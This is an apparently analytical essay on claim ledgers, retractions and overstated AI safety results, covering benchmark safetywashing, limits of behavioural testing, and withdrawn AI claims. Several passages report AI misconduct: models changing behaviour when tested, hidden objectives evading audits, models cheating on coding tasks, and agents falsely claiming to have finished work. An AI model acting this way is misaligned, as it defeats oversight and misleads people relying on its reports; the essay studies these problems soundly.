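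The ledger's history suggests that this judgement can be wrong. An earlier version of the project found, over 225 runs, that the evidence gate had no effect on the quality of claims. The developers call this a properly powered negative result, but the ledger lists the claim as blocked, which usually means evidence is missing, when "contradicted" would fit better. The ledger also admits a later claim that the evidence gate does contribute to quality. Later evidence may well justify that, but a reader who searched for contradicted claims would miss the earlier null result.

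A more detailed record could prevent some of these mistakes. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* proposes linking each claim to the exact value it relies on and the comparison it makes, and storing the checker's verdict as a separate record. In its worked example, an AI agent credits a method with raising accuracy by 4.2 points, although the logged results show less improvement than that, or no improvement at all. The checker extracts both numbers and attaches the verdict "unsupported" with the reason, whereas a check that only looked for the log file would have accepted the claim.

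Keeping the ledger outside the AI agent that does the research also matters, because an agent that keeps its list of claims in the conversation where it writes the paper can change the list to suit the paper. A summary made when the conversation ends may also leave out the blocked claims. A versioned file makes such changes visible.

*ResearchLoop* does not claim that its admission rule improves research. It warns that a claim with a complete trail of evidence can still be scientifically weak, and that gates can turn into paperwork if they reward the volume of documents. It also says that a checklist or a standard template might be enough for some projects, but it does not compare itself with either.

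### Keeping replaced claims in view

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a ledger in a programme much closer to AI safety, which measures the internal workings of language models to find out how they decide to refuse harmful requests. Every number in a draft has to match a row in the ledger, and a number without one counts as an error until somebody adds the row.

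The ledger also contains a register of superseded claims, each stored beside its replacement. One entry concerns an analysis that split an internal signal into parts that should have added up to the whole. They added up to 3.05 times the whole because the calculation left out a scaling step. With that step included, the ratio is 0.9999. Another entry concerns a score for whether adding harmful content to a request affected a model more than removing it did. The score was +0.82 at one layer of the model but −0.28 at an earlier layer, before the model's answer was settled.

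Reblitz-Richardson picks out these entries because they are the ones someone working from an old draft would most likely bring back as findings.

The register also has to be kept up to date. A third entry replaces a headline result from a sample of 11 with a weaker verdict from a sample of 23. A later test superseded the weaker verdict, but the paper's account of the register still lists that verdict as the replacement. A reader who follows the link therefore reaches another outdated claim. A register should either link to the newest version or mark every outdated one.

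The ledger also did not prevent an error in a properly recorded result. An earlier paper from the programme reported that late layers of a model were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones. Most of that difference came from the larger scale of activity in late layers, and correcting for scale reduced the ratio to about 2. Nobody noticed the mistake during the working sessions, although the result was reread many times. A reviewer with no memory of those sessions found it after publication while rereading the ledger. Reblitz-Richardson does not claim that the programme's written checks would have caught it earlier, and adds that the paper can report only the failures that somebody happened to find.

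### Permitted changes of status

A ledger also needs rules about which changes of status it allows. The fullest set is in the design by Miracle and colleagues for storing an organisation's judgements. Their five standings allow these moves:

| Change | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| New claim → proposed | A person or the software writes a claim that has some support |
| Proposed → accepted | A person accepts it, or it passes an automatic rule |
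| Proposed or accepted → contested | The software records a conflict with another claim that still stands |
| Contested → its earlier standing | The rival claim falls, or a person decides that the conflict was spurious |
| Any standing → retracted | No justification remains supported, or a person rejects the claim |
| Retracted → proposed | Lost evidence returns |
| Any standing → superseded | A revised claim replaces it |

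The automatic rule accepts a claim if its supporting evidence comes from at least two documents, all of that evidence still stands, the software has found no conflict, and the claim has never been retracted. An organisation can switch the rule off and require a person to accept every claim. A safety programme probably should do this, because two documents can repeat the same mistake.

The rules are stricter for a claim that has fallen before. If the claim fell because its evidence disappeared, it can become "proposed" again when the evidence returns, but only a person can accept it. If a person rejected the claim, the return of evidence does not reinstate it. This seems sensible, since a past failure is useful information for the next reviewer.

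"Contested" fills a gap in the four labels. If an outside team reports that the monitor for deceptive AI plans flags 88% of them, and another team gets 60% on a similar test, "active" sounds too confident and "retracted" too final until somebody works out why the results differ. A programme limited to the four labels would have to choose one of them or explain the dispute in a note.

Failed predictions also need their own status. Lei and Lei report that the AITRAP platform's server rejected the word "refuted", so the author had to publish the refutation as an ordinary entry and set the claim's status to "not submitted". A search by status would not have shown that the claim had failed a test. Lei and Lei recommend adding a "refuted" status and checking each verdict again at least once. In their case, a recount two days later found that 11 of 82 links (13.4%) fitted the prediction, still far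 below the required 50%.

The same episode shows why a ledger should record the method behind each verdict. The author's first script found that none of the 79 links fitted the prediction, but it was comparing shortened identifiers with full ones, so it could never have found a match. The registered procedure required the script to reproduce nine known cases before being used for the verdict, and the script failed that check. The corrected script found nine matches. The prediction would have failed either way, but without the check the ledger would have contained a false number.

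Many predictions are neither fully confirmed nor refuted. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026), a paper about research choices that usually go unreported, reports the outcomes of ten predictions that its authors registered before computing the results. The results refuted five outright and partly confirmed four, and the tenth was never tested. Labelling every prediction either "confirmed" or "refuted" would have misdescribed the other five. Two of the refuted predictions had correct premises but wrong conclusions, and separate labels for premise and conclusion would have shown that the premises were correct.

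### When one claim falls

Claims often rest on other claims, so one error can invalidate several. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026 describing an internal AI model's progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

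A statement can be true even if a proof of it fails. When OpenAI withdrew its claim to have proved certain statements, any that had been open before the release became open again. A ledger should therefore have separate entries for "this statement is true" and "this paper proves it". If a sign error breaks the proof, the ledger should mark the claim of proof "retracted" and return the statement to "conjecture".

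The ledger also needs links between claims, so that someone who finds an error in one of the 722 manuscripts can look up which others use the faulty step, rather than having to remember the connections or check the other 721. Lean's list of the axioms behind a theorem is a good model for this.

Software for tracking such links goes back to the late 1970s, when the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which stores each belief with the reasons for it. According to *AutoResearch*, the system labels each belief "in" or "out", and when someone withdraws an assumption, it revises the beliefs that depended on it.

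Miracle and colleagues adapt Doyle's method. When a piece of evidence or a claim loses its support, their software finds every claim that depends on it, directly or through other claims, and rechecks each one once, starting with those closest to the evidence. The design forbids circular support, so two claims cannot be supported only by each other.

This works only if the ledger records which pieces of evidence a claim needs together and which are alternatives. Suppose the claim about the monitor could rest on either of two foundations:

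- the outside team's test, together with an audit showing that the test plans were varied
- a full replication by another team

If the outside team withdraws its test, the claim still stands on the replication. If the replication is withdrawn too, the claim should fall even though the audit is still sound, because auditing the test plans doesn't measure how many of them the monitor catches. A simpler ledger that linked the claim separately to the test, the audit and the replication would wrongly let the claim stand on the audit alone. *AutoResearch* therefore stores sets of evidence. A claim stands as long as every item in at least one set stands, along with any premises that all the sets share.

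Software can't follow a link that nobody recorded. *AutoResearch* tested this on artificial research records by removing some of the links and then withdrawing evidence. Of the statements that should have been blocked, 17.2% stayed in the manuscript when 5% of the links were missing, and 24.2% stayed when 10% were missing. These percentages are higher than the percentages of missing links because losing one link from a set can leave the whole claim unprotected.

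False links also let invalid statements survive, because a false link looks like an alternative source of support. At a rate of 10% false links, 23.4% of invalid statements survived, and at 30%, 61.2% did. Splitting every group of jointly needed evidence into separate links let 57.1% survive. The records were artificial, so these percentages probably won't carry over to real projects, and *AutoResearch* does not measure how completely real researchers record their links. Its ledger also links claims only to evidence, not to one another, so representing the OpenAI case would require entering the faulty construction as evidence for the two papers that depend on it.

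In the design by Miracle and colleagues, a retraction spreads to dependent claims but a dispute does not. If a new source contradicts a claim, the claims that depend on it keep their status, and the software can still accept new ones. This prevents one mistaken dispute from casting doubt on a whole branch of work. But someone may be relying on a dependent claim to decide whether to release an AI model, so a safety ledger should at least display the dispute beside every claim that depends on the disputed one.

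### Why the weakest premise is a poor guide

*AutoResearch* also gives each claim a level based on its evidence. Evidence scores 0 if someone has proposed it, 1 if someone has accepted it and 2 if software has verified its origin. The rule for a claim is:

Level of claim = the highest, over its surviving sets of evidence, of the lowest score in each set

Each set is rated by its lowest score, and the claim takes the rating of its highest-rated set. If the members of one set score 2, 2 and 0 and those of another score 1 and 1, the claim gets level 1.

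That works well for tracking checks, since a claim with one unchecked file has not been fully checked. *AutoResearch* warns that the level records only these checks. "Verified" means that the software has confirmed, for example, that the recorded files are unchanged, the run finished or the reported number can be reproduced. It does not mean that the experiment was a good test of the claim.

As a guide to how much to believe a conclusion, the weakest premise can be badly misleading. Suppose a conclusion is true only if five conjectures are all true, that each has an 80% chance of being true, and that they are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about the others. The probability of the conclusion is

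0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or about 33%. "No stronger than the weakest premise" is correct as a limit, because the conclusion can't be more likely than 80%. Someone who treats that limit as an estimate will believe the conclusion more than twice as much as they should. Every premise is probably true, and the conclusion is probably false.

If a conclusion depends on five independent conjectures, each must be about 96% likely for the conclusion to be 80% likely. Few AI safety claims that deserve the label "conjecture" are that secure. The conclusion's probability falls quickly as premises are added, to about 11% with ten conjectures that are each 80% likely.

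The four labels don't show this difference, because the conclusion at 33% and each of its premises at 80% would all be labelled "conjecture". An easy improvement would be to print the number of unproven premises beside each claim, as in "conjecture, depends on five unproven premises". The ledger already contains that information if it records links between claims.

Bengio and colleagues list four ingredients in their safety argument: the bound with its condition on training, the rarity of dangerous predictors, training that ignores the effects of predictions, and a neutral choice of data and starting assumptions. They give no probabilities for these. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding in a real system, the chance that all four held would be about 41%. A reader who judged each ingredient plausible on its own could easily miss how much less likely it is that all four hold together.

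Independence is a strong assumption, though. If the five conjectures in the earlier example all depend on one shared assumption, so that they are all true or all false together, the conclusion is 80% likely. If instead only one conjecture can fail at a time, the five 20% chances of failure add up to 100% and the conclusion is certain to be false. A ledger that records only the individual probabilities therefore leaves the probability of the conclusion anywhere from 0% to 80%.

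Claims from one research programme often share data, methods and code, so they tend to fail together. This makes 33% too pessimistic for a conclusion that needs all of them, but it also raises the risk that the programme loses many results at once. Suppose a reader of the OpenAI release had given each of the three withdrawn preprints an independent 5% chance of containing a fatal error. That reader would have put the chance of losing all three at one in 8,000. The real chance was probably much closer to one in 20, because the two dependent papers used a construction that the same sign error invalidated.

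## How does AI safety research come to be overstated?

Labelling claims does little good if researchers misjudge what their evidence supports, which is easy to do in AI safety. The most important claims are often negative, for example that a model won't help anyone build a weapon or has no hidden aims of its own. A test can show that a model did something dangerous, but a test in which it did nothing dangerous is much weaker evidence that it never will.

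### Claims that something will not happen

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes two ways in which safety research differs from other AI research. Most AI researchers try to show what a system can do and report its average performance, whereas safety researchers have to show what nobody can make a system do and care more about the worst case. If a model passes 99.9% of its tests, Navaie considers the 0.1% it fails more informative.

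A model can pass every test and still fail in use. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of requests, and testers try n requests at random. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n. So if 1,000 tests find no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Even then, the result would cover only requests like those tested, and people trying to misuse a model will look for different ones.

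A model may also behave differently during testing. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests are not enough to show that a model has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive. A model that hides an objective during tests gives the same answers as a model without one, so an auditor can't use the answers to tell them apart. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are good enough to show that a model has some capability, or to bound how biased it is.

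Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would always pass the tests, the estimate stays at 10% however many similar tests the auditor adds. If the tests would expose such a model half the time, a pass lowers the estimate to about 5%. "Cannot verify" is therefore right if verifying means proving, but behavioural tests still provide some evidence as long as models sometimes fail to hide such objectives, though nobody knows how often they fail.

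Governments increasingly ask for evidence about hidden properties. Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments with the access that outside testers usually get. In each of their seven main examples, the access was insufficient for at least one claim. The comparison involves a lot of judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text. A safety claim can be true and still be what they call "fragile", meaning that outsiders can't reproduce the check or that the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim.

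Seth and Sankarapu propose also looking inside the model. A developer would supply a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity), an experiment showing which parts of the model matter for the behaviour, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But measuring this requires knowing which responses are deceptive, and nobody has those labels for a real hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that internal evidence could prove fragile too. They think governments should demand narrower claims from developers if outsiders can't reproduce the evidence, and that seems right.

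### From a benchmark score to a property of the system

The easiest way to overstate a safety result is probably to treat a benchmark score as a property of the system. For example, if a model refuses 94% of the requests in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, it is easy to write that the model "refuses harmful requests".

That step assumes that models have a general tendency to refuse harmful requests and that HarmBench measures it. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) proposes testing this by checking that a single underlying dimension accounts for how models pass and fail, and that a model's developer has no separate effect on its score. Safety scores in general may not meet these conditions. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites an analysis by Gringras in which results on one safety benchmark barely generalised to others, so the safest model on one benchmark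 could easily do badly on another.

The choice of test items can also lead to overstated results. Ulurmak and Kurban report a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, in which 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on items that were convenient to collect. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) cites a review of 210 safety benchmarks, in which 94% disclosed uncertainty about how to label their items. Developers often responded by dropping borderline cases. That makes scoring more reliable, but a high score is then weak evidence of how a model handles requests whose harmfulness is unclear.

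A safety score can also rise for reasons that have nothing to do with safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the word in their title for the practice of presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. To find out which benchmarks allow it, they took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability and put them on a common scale. They then calculated the weighted combination of scores that varied most from model to model, which captured about 71% of the variation. Each model's value on this combination served as its capability score:

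Capability correlation = rank correlation, across models, of capability score and safety score

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Some of the safety benchmarks were just as closely tied to capability:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | The model copes with deliberately tricky language | 81.5% |
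| MT-Bench | An AI judge likes the model's answers | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer the model's answers | 62.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | The model resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | The model lacks hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

A company should expect a better MT-Bench score just from training a larger model, and could advertise that score as progress on alignment. About half of the benchmarks Ren and colleagues studied had this weakness. They blame public relations, grant applications written to appeal to safety funders, and a habit of counting anything from a safety team as safety research. They recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that developers claim a safety improvement only when it is larger than general progress would explain.

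A benchmark that correlates highly with capabilities can still be useful, because some safety properties may really improve as models become more capable. In the LessWrong discussion *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a commenter who appears to be one of the paper's authors adds that if capable and weak models get nearly the same score, a real safety technique can still stand out, however high the correlation.

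The measurements from 2024 are now history, but researchers have continued to find similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1, and its precision is the share of records that are unsafe, here 52.7%. This gives

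F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.690

which beat five of the 21 models tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, would have given the program 0.5, the same as guessing.

Some benchmarks do not track capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models use dangerous capabilities, found little connection between this tendency and general ability. It measured general ability by Chatbot Arena rating, which Ren and colleagues had examined as an alignment benchmark. The same leaderboard can therefore be used as evidence of alignment in one paper and of capability in another.

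### Theorems without assumptions and mitigations without failures

A theorem is true only under its assumptions, and people tend to drop these when they repeat it. Bowman (2021) describes an example in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a language model trained only on text "cannot in principle" learn meaning. This follows if "meaning" is the relation between language and the world outside it, because such a model has no contact with that world. Under this definition, a program could translate flawlessly without having learned meaning. Later papers cited the argument as if it showed that particular models understood language poorly. One used it to motivate a new training technique, although the argument applies equally to any model trained only on text.

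A summary could also overstate the safety bound that Bengio and colleagues proved. For example, "Training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor" leaves out the condition on training and the unproven assumption that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with.

When authors report on mitigations, they more often leave out the failures. A paper may report that a safeguard blocked 99% of attacks without describing the attacks that succeeded, or may test the safeguard only where it works well. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier research on models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. Standard safety training removed the misbehaviour in tests resembling a chat, but not when the models worked as agents, so someone who ran only the chat tests would have reported a complete success.

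The same paper measured how often AI agents misreport their own work. OpenAI had earlier reported reducing false claims by its o3 model by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. When the later GPT-5.6 models left a review unfinished, they claimed to have completed it in 48.4% of cases and gave a misleading account in 93.6%. This shows that a mitigation reported for one model and one kind of task may not solve the problem elsewhere. It doesn't show that OpenAI's training was useless, because there was no comparison with GPT-5.6 models trained without it.

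False reports from agents matter more as AI does more of the research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents could produce badly misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive. People would find it harder to spot errors in the agents' work than in human work, and an assessment might draw on so many related results that nobody noticed they shared a mistake.

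### How well do papers check their claims?

Navaie tried to measure some of these habits. The pilot study covered ten alignment papers: four on training models from human feedback, three on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness. Navaie alone judged whether each paper showed five signs of good practice:

| Sign | Papers | 95% interval |
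|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Cites independent verification | 0 of 10 | 0–27.8% |
| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Reports results completely | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |

The pilot is good evidence that alignment papers do not commonly cite independent verification, but ten papers are too few to tell whether none do or a tenth do. If half of all alignment papers did, the chance of finding none in a random sample of ten would be about 0.1%. The chance would be about 11% if one in five did, and about 35% if one in ten did.

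This reasoning assumes that the ten papers are typical and that Navaie classified them correctly, and the intervals don't allow for errors in either assumption. A low score is also likely because a paper counted as verified only if it cited a replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its own central claim, and replications usually come after publication. The result is therefore better evidence of what readers can rely on when a paper appears than of whether anyone checks it later. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way.

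Navaie also ran a separate audit of eight influential papers from 2017 to 2023, scoring each from 0 (absent) to 2 (fully met) on eight proposed principles:

- *Transparency*: register hypotheses in advance and release code, data and models, with documented exceptions for dangerous material.
- *Full reporting*: include failures and null results, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest.
- *Proportionate claims*: match the strength of every claim to measured evidence.
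- *Independent verification*: get at least one outside team to try to break any major safety claim.
- *Stewardship*: keep datasets, benchmarks and models in stable, documented versions.
- *Institutional scepticism*: make red-team review the default and publish the critiques.
- *Uncertainty accounting*: keep a current register of assumptions, known unknowns and possible failures.
- *Epistemic hygiene*: keep speculation apart from fact, partly by labelling conjectures clearly.

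Full reporting and uncertainty accounting averaged 0 in every group of papers, and proportionate claims averaged 1. Together with the pilot, these averages suggest that authors readily write a paragraph about limitations but rarely keep a structured record of what could be wrong.

A second coder scored three of the eight papers, giving 24 scores to compare, and the two coders agreed on 83% of them. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.79. It is calculated as

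κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

with a two-point difference counting four times as much as a one-point difference. The coders' disagreement was thus about a fifth of what chance would produce. This is encouraging evidence that two people can apply the rubric in the same way. It doesn't show that the eight papers represent the field, which Navaie doesn't claim, or that papers with higher scores contain better research.

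Navaie overstates one result of the audit by describing independent verification as near zero in every group, when the group averages are 0.75, 0, 1 and 1. It is still possible that no paper had independent verification, because a score of 1 means strong internal checks but no outside ones.

The eighth principle, "epistemic hygiene", comes closest to claim-status labels, but the audit did not score whether the eight papers labelled their conjectures. The scoring rubric replaces this principle with "decision relevance", and coders check whether a paper explains how people should use its results.

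The code's requirements grow with the stakes. For exploratory work, authors need only label conjectures, list the main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe also needs outside verification and a red-team report, and a claim used to justify releasing a model must normally meet all eight principles. Authors may withhold dangerous material if a review committee approves and publicly logs the restriction. The proposal also includes measures against box-ticking. Navaie describes the code as a proposal that has yet to be validated and calls for a trial with a journal, funder or laboratory.

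### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Vishwarupe and colleagues explain why independent verification is so difficult for the most capable models. They list five types of safety claim, with the material that outsiders would need to check each one:

| Type of claim | Example | Needed to check it | Usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench | Prompts, judging method, model version, scoring rules | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the pass mark |
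| Better alignment | Training on human feedback cuts toxic output by 80% | Training settings, reward model, evaluation software, original model | Reward model and evaluation software |
| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no serious help with weapons of mass destruction | Test procedure, danger threshold and its rationale, scope of the tests | Procedure and rationale |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak attempts | Jailbreaks, the model's written principles, scoring rules, model version | Jailbreaks and scoring rules |
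| Overall risk | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A precise method and access for independent testers |

The last column gives their view of typical practice, not a count. They argue that AI has an "evidential inversion", in which the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. Researchers can rerun an ordinary image-recognition test from public code and data, but a claim that a model is safe enough to release may come with only a summary.

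They want NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to require an inventory of safety claims with a paper whenever authors go beyond reporting a score and argue that a model is safe enough, below some danger threshold or ready for release. Authors would state which version of the model they tested and under what conditions. If they made the evidence public, they could make the claim without qualification. If only a confidential panel could see the evidence, they would have to qualify the claim. If nobody outside could see it, they could mention the claim as background but could not use it to justify a release.

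This rule works much like a status label, except that the status depends on who can check the evidence. But a reproducible test can still be a bad one. Anyone could rerun R-Judge and get the same misleading score for the program that always answers "unsafe". The rule would also cover only papers submitted to the conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, but a company can still announce a release in its own report.

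### Underclaiming

Researchers can also err in the opposite direction, by making AI systems seem less capable than they are. Bowman calls this "underclaiming". In 2017, for example, Jia and Liang showed that adding a misleading sentence to a passage could fool the best reading-comprehension systems. The best system they studied scored 81 on the ordinary test and 39 on the harder of two misleading versions. By 2019 a newer model scored 89 and 69, but influential papers kept citing the 2017 result as a weakness of current systems.

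AI safety research comes to be overstated partly because studies of a model's weaknesses take time. Bowman sampled ten such papers from a 2021 conference and found that none examined a model released after summer 2019. A reader who combined them with the latest announcements would compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones.

Tests can also exaggerate failure. If researchers keep only the questions that a model gets wrong, the model scores zero on the resulting test, however good it is. The same happens when a red team collects only the prompts that defeat a safeguard. The safeguard fails on every prompt in the collection, but researchers can't tell from this how often it fails in ordinary use.

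Bowman gives two reasons why underclaiming does harm. A company that can see its system working well has little reason to trust researchers who call it useless, so it may ignore their accurate warnings about bias. People who underestimate current systems will also prepare too late for more powerful ones. The second reason seems especially important for AI safety, where understating what a model can do often means understating the danger.

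Bowman recommends that anyone reporting a failure say which model failed, whether it was well behind the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. A safety programme could easily add these three facts to its labels. More caution alone would not help, because labelling a well-tested warning "conjecture" would also be underclaiming.

### Who acts on the claims?

Funders use safety claims to decide which research to support, so researchers have a reason to describe general AI work as safety work. Regulators also rely on safety claims. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them using standardised, up-to-date methods, and Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office draws on peer-reviewed research when it sets standards.

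Developers use safety claims to justify releasing models, and twelve leading companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Other companies then build products on those models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that a supplier may change a model without notice, so the evidence for a product's safety may apply to a version no longer in use.

Decision-makers can't rely on journals to have caught errors. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), none of the research it cites on safety cases for alignment had gone through formal peer review, probably because the field moves quickly.

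Documented cases of decisions that rested on an overstated safety result are hard to find, partly because much of the evidence is confidential. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside organisations ran their own evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that important parts of the risk assessment remained redacted and that outsiders could not reproduce the main safety claims. The public therefore can't tell whether those claims are correct.

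The closest example is a Google DeepMind safety case about scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) compares the main claim in the document's diagram with the text. The claim in the diagram is that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the abstract describes it only as "almost certainly incapable", and the text is mostly about harm through scheming. The diagram also refers to "model X" in "deployment Y", although the evidence is about specific models used inside the company. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm of any kind. They still warned that someone who read only the main claim might think it covered people misusing the model.

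## Which AI results have been publicly withdrawn?

Researchers and companies that have overstated an AI result rarely retract it formally. More often they correct a number, reword a sentence or delete a post. Readers learn very different amounts from each of these:

- *Journal retraction*: a journal tells readers to stop relying on an article and publishes a notice, which should stay attached to the article. *Retractions in Arts and Humanities* (2023) sorts the usual reasons into honest mistakes and misconduct.
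- *arXiv withdrawal*: an author marks a paper as withdrawn on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. A short comment gives the reason, and older versions usually remain available.
- *Disavowal*: an institution announces that it no longer trusts a piece of its own members' work. It may have no power to mark or remove the paper.
- *Correction*: the authors fix part of a result and keep the rest.
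- *Narrowed claim*: the authors keep the result but say that it covers less than they first suggested.
- *Deleted post*: the author removes the claim, and often nothing replaces it.

A withdrawn result is not necessarily wrong. At conferences run by ACM, a large publisher of computing research, editors can require authors to withdraw an accepted paper for breaking registration or attendance rules. Withdrawal comments on arXiv can also be vague. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025), which drew on papers withdrawn by September 2024, found that many comments mentioned only "some mistakes". Several authors gave the same reason, a crucial sign error in equation 1, apparently because arXiv had once supplied that sentence as a template. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) searched about 2,600 withdrawn mathematics papers for comments saying that the result was already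 known. Of the 26 papers it could use, 14 did not name the earlier work.

### The MIT preprint on materials discovery

The most serious recent case was Toner-Rodgers (2024), *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which described a randomised rollout of an AI tool to 1,018 scientists at a large US company. Supposedly, scientists who used the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little. The abstract stated these results as fact. The only sign that readers should be careful was that the paper was a preprint, which no journal had accepted.

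Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, read the paper and thought the tool sounded too good for its date. He also wondered why a company with such valuable software would keep it secret. On 5 January 2025 he emailed Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists who had championed the work. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that the economists began investigating and took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee in February.

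MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) appeared on 16 May, 131 days after Elkan's email. In it, MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Student privacy law prevented MIT from publishing its review's findings, so it told readers to stop relying on the paper without explaining exactly why. Dugan and Lahart later reported that Toner-Rodgers appeared to have invented the whole study. Corning and 3M, the only US materials companies Elkan knew of with that many scientists, both denied running the experiment. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them.

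The delay mattered because people kept using the paper. Toner-Rodgers presented it at a workshop on 5 March. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a Congressional Research Service report of 27 March and a European Central Bank publication of 1 April among the documents that drew on it. MIT's committee had the case by then, but its review was confidential, so neither institution could easily have found out. A public note in February saying only that the data were under review might have prevented both citations. But it would have been unfair to the author if the complaint had proved groundless, which is probably the strongest reason for keeping such reviews private.

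MIT understood that only authors can request a withdrawal from arXiv. Toner-Rodgers had not made the request when told to, so MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. The economics index IDEAS kept the full abstract on display, and its entry is marked "revised May 2025" with no mention of a withdrawal.

A claim-status label would probably not have helped much here. An author who invents data can also choose a label to match, and this paper described its evidence in enough detail to qualify as "active" under this report's definition. A claim ledger might have helped more, because it would have kept the numbers from earlier versions. In a draft from April 2024, the scientists worked in 421 teams and AI produced more than three-quarters of the ideas. A version five months later reported 221 teams and put AI's share at 57%. A reviewer who saw both sets of numbers could have asked why the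 size of a finished experiment had changed.

### The Erdős posts

In October 2025 a status label contributed to an overclaim. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician. According to The Decoder, Bloom marks a problem "open" if he doesn't personally know of a solution, so an "open" problem may already have been solved.

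eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the wording changed. After a modest first post, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's model GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open". That was accurate, because GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The list's label had become a claim about the whole of mathematics.

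Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025). Weil admitted the error within days. Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down* reports his explanation that he had misunderstood Sellke's post. Weil deleted his own post, which is now available only in quotations and screenshots.

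The deletion also made it easy to forget that part of the claim was true. GPT-5 had found ten solutions that the maintainer of a specialist list had missed, which is a useful result for a literature search. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers from the internet and presented them as its own. Sellke's post had not presented them that way, so this criticism was also overstated. A correction reading "GPT-5 found existing solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open" would have served readers better than deleting the claim.

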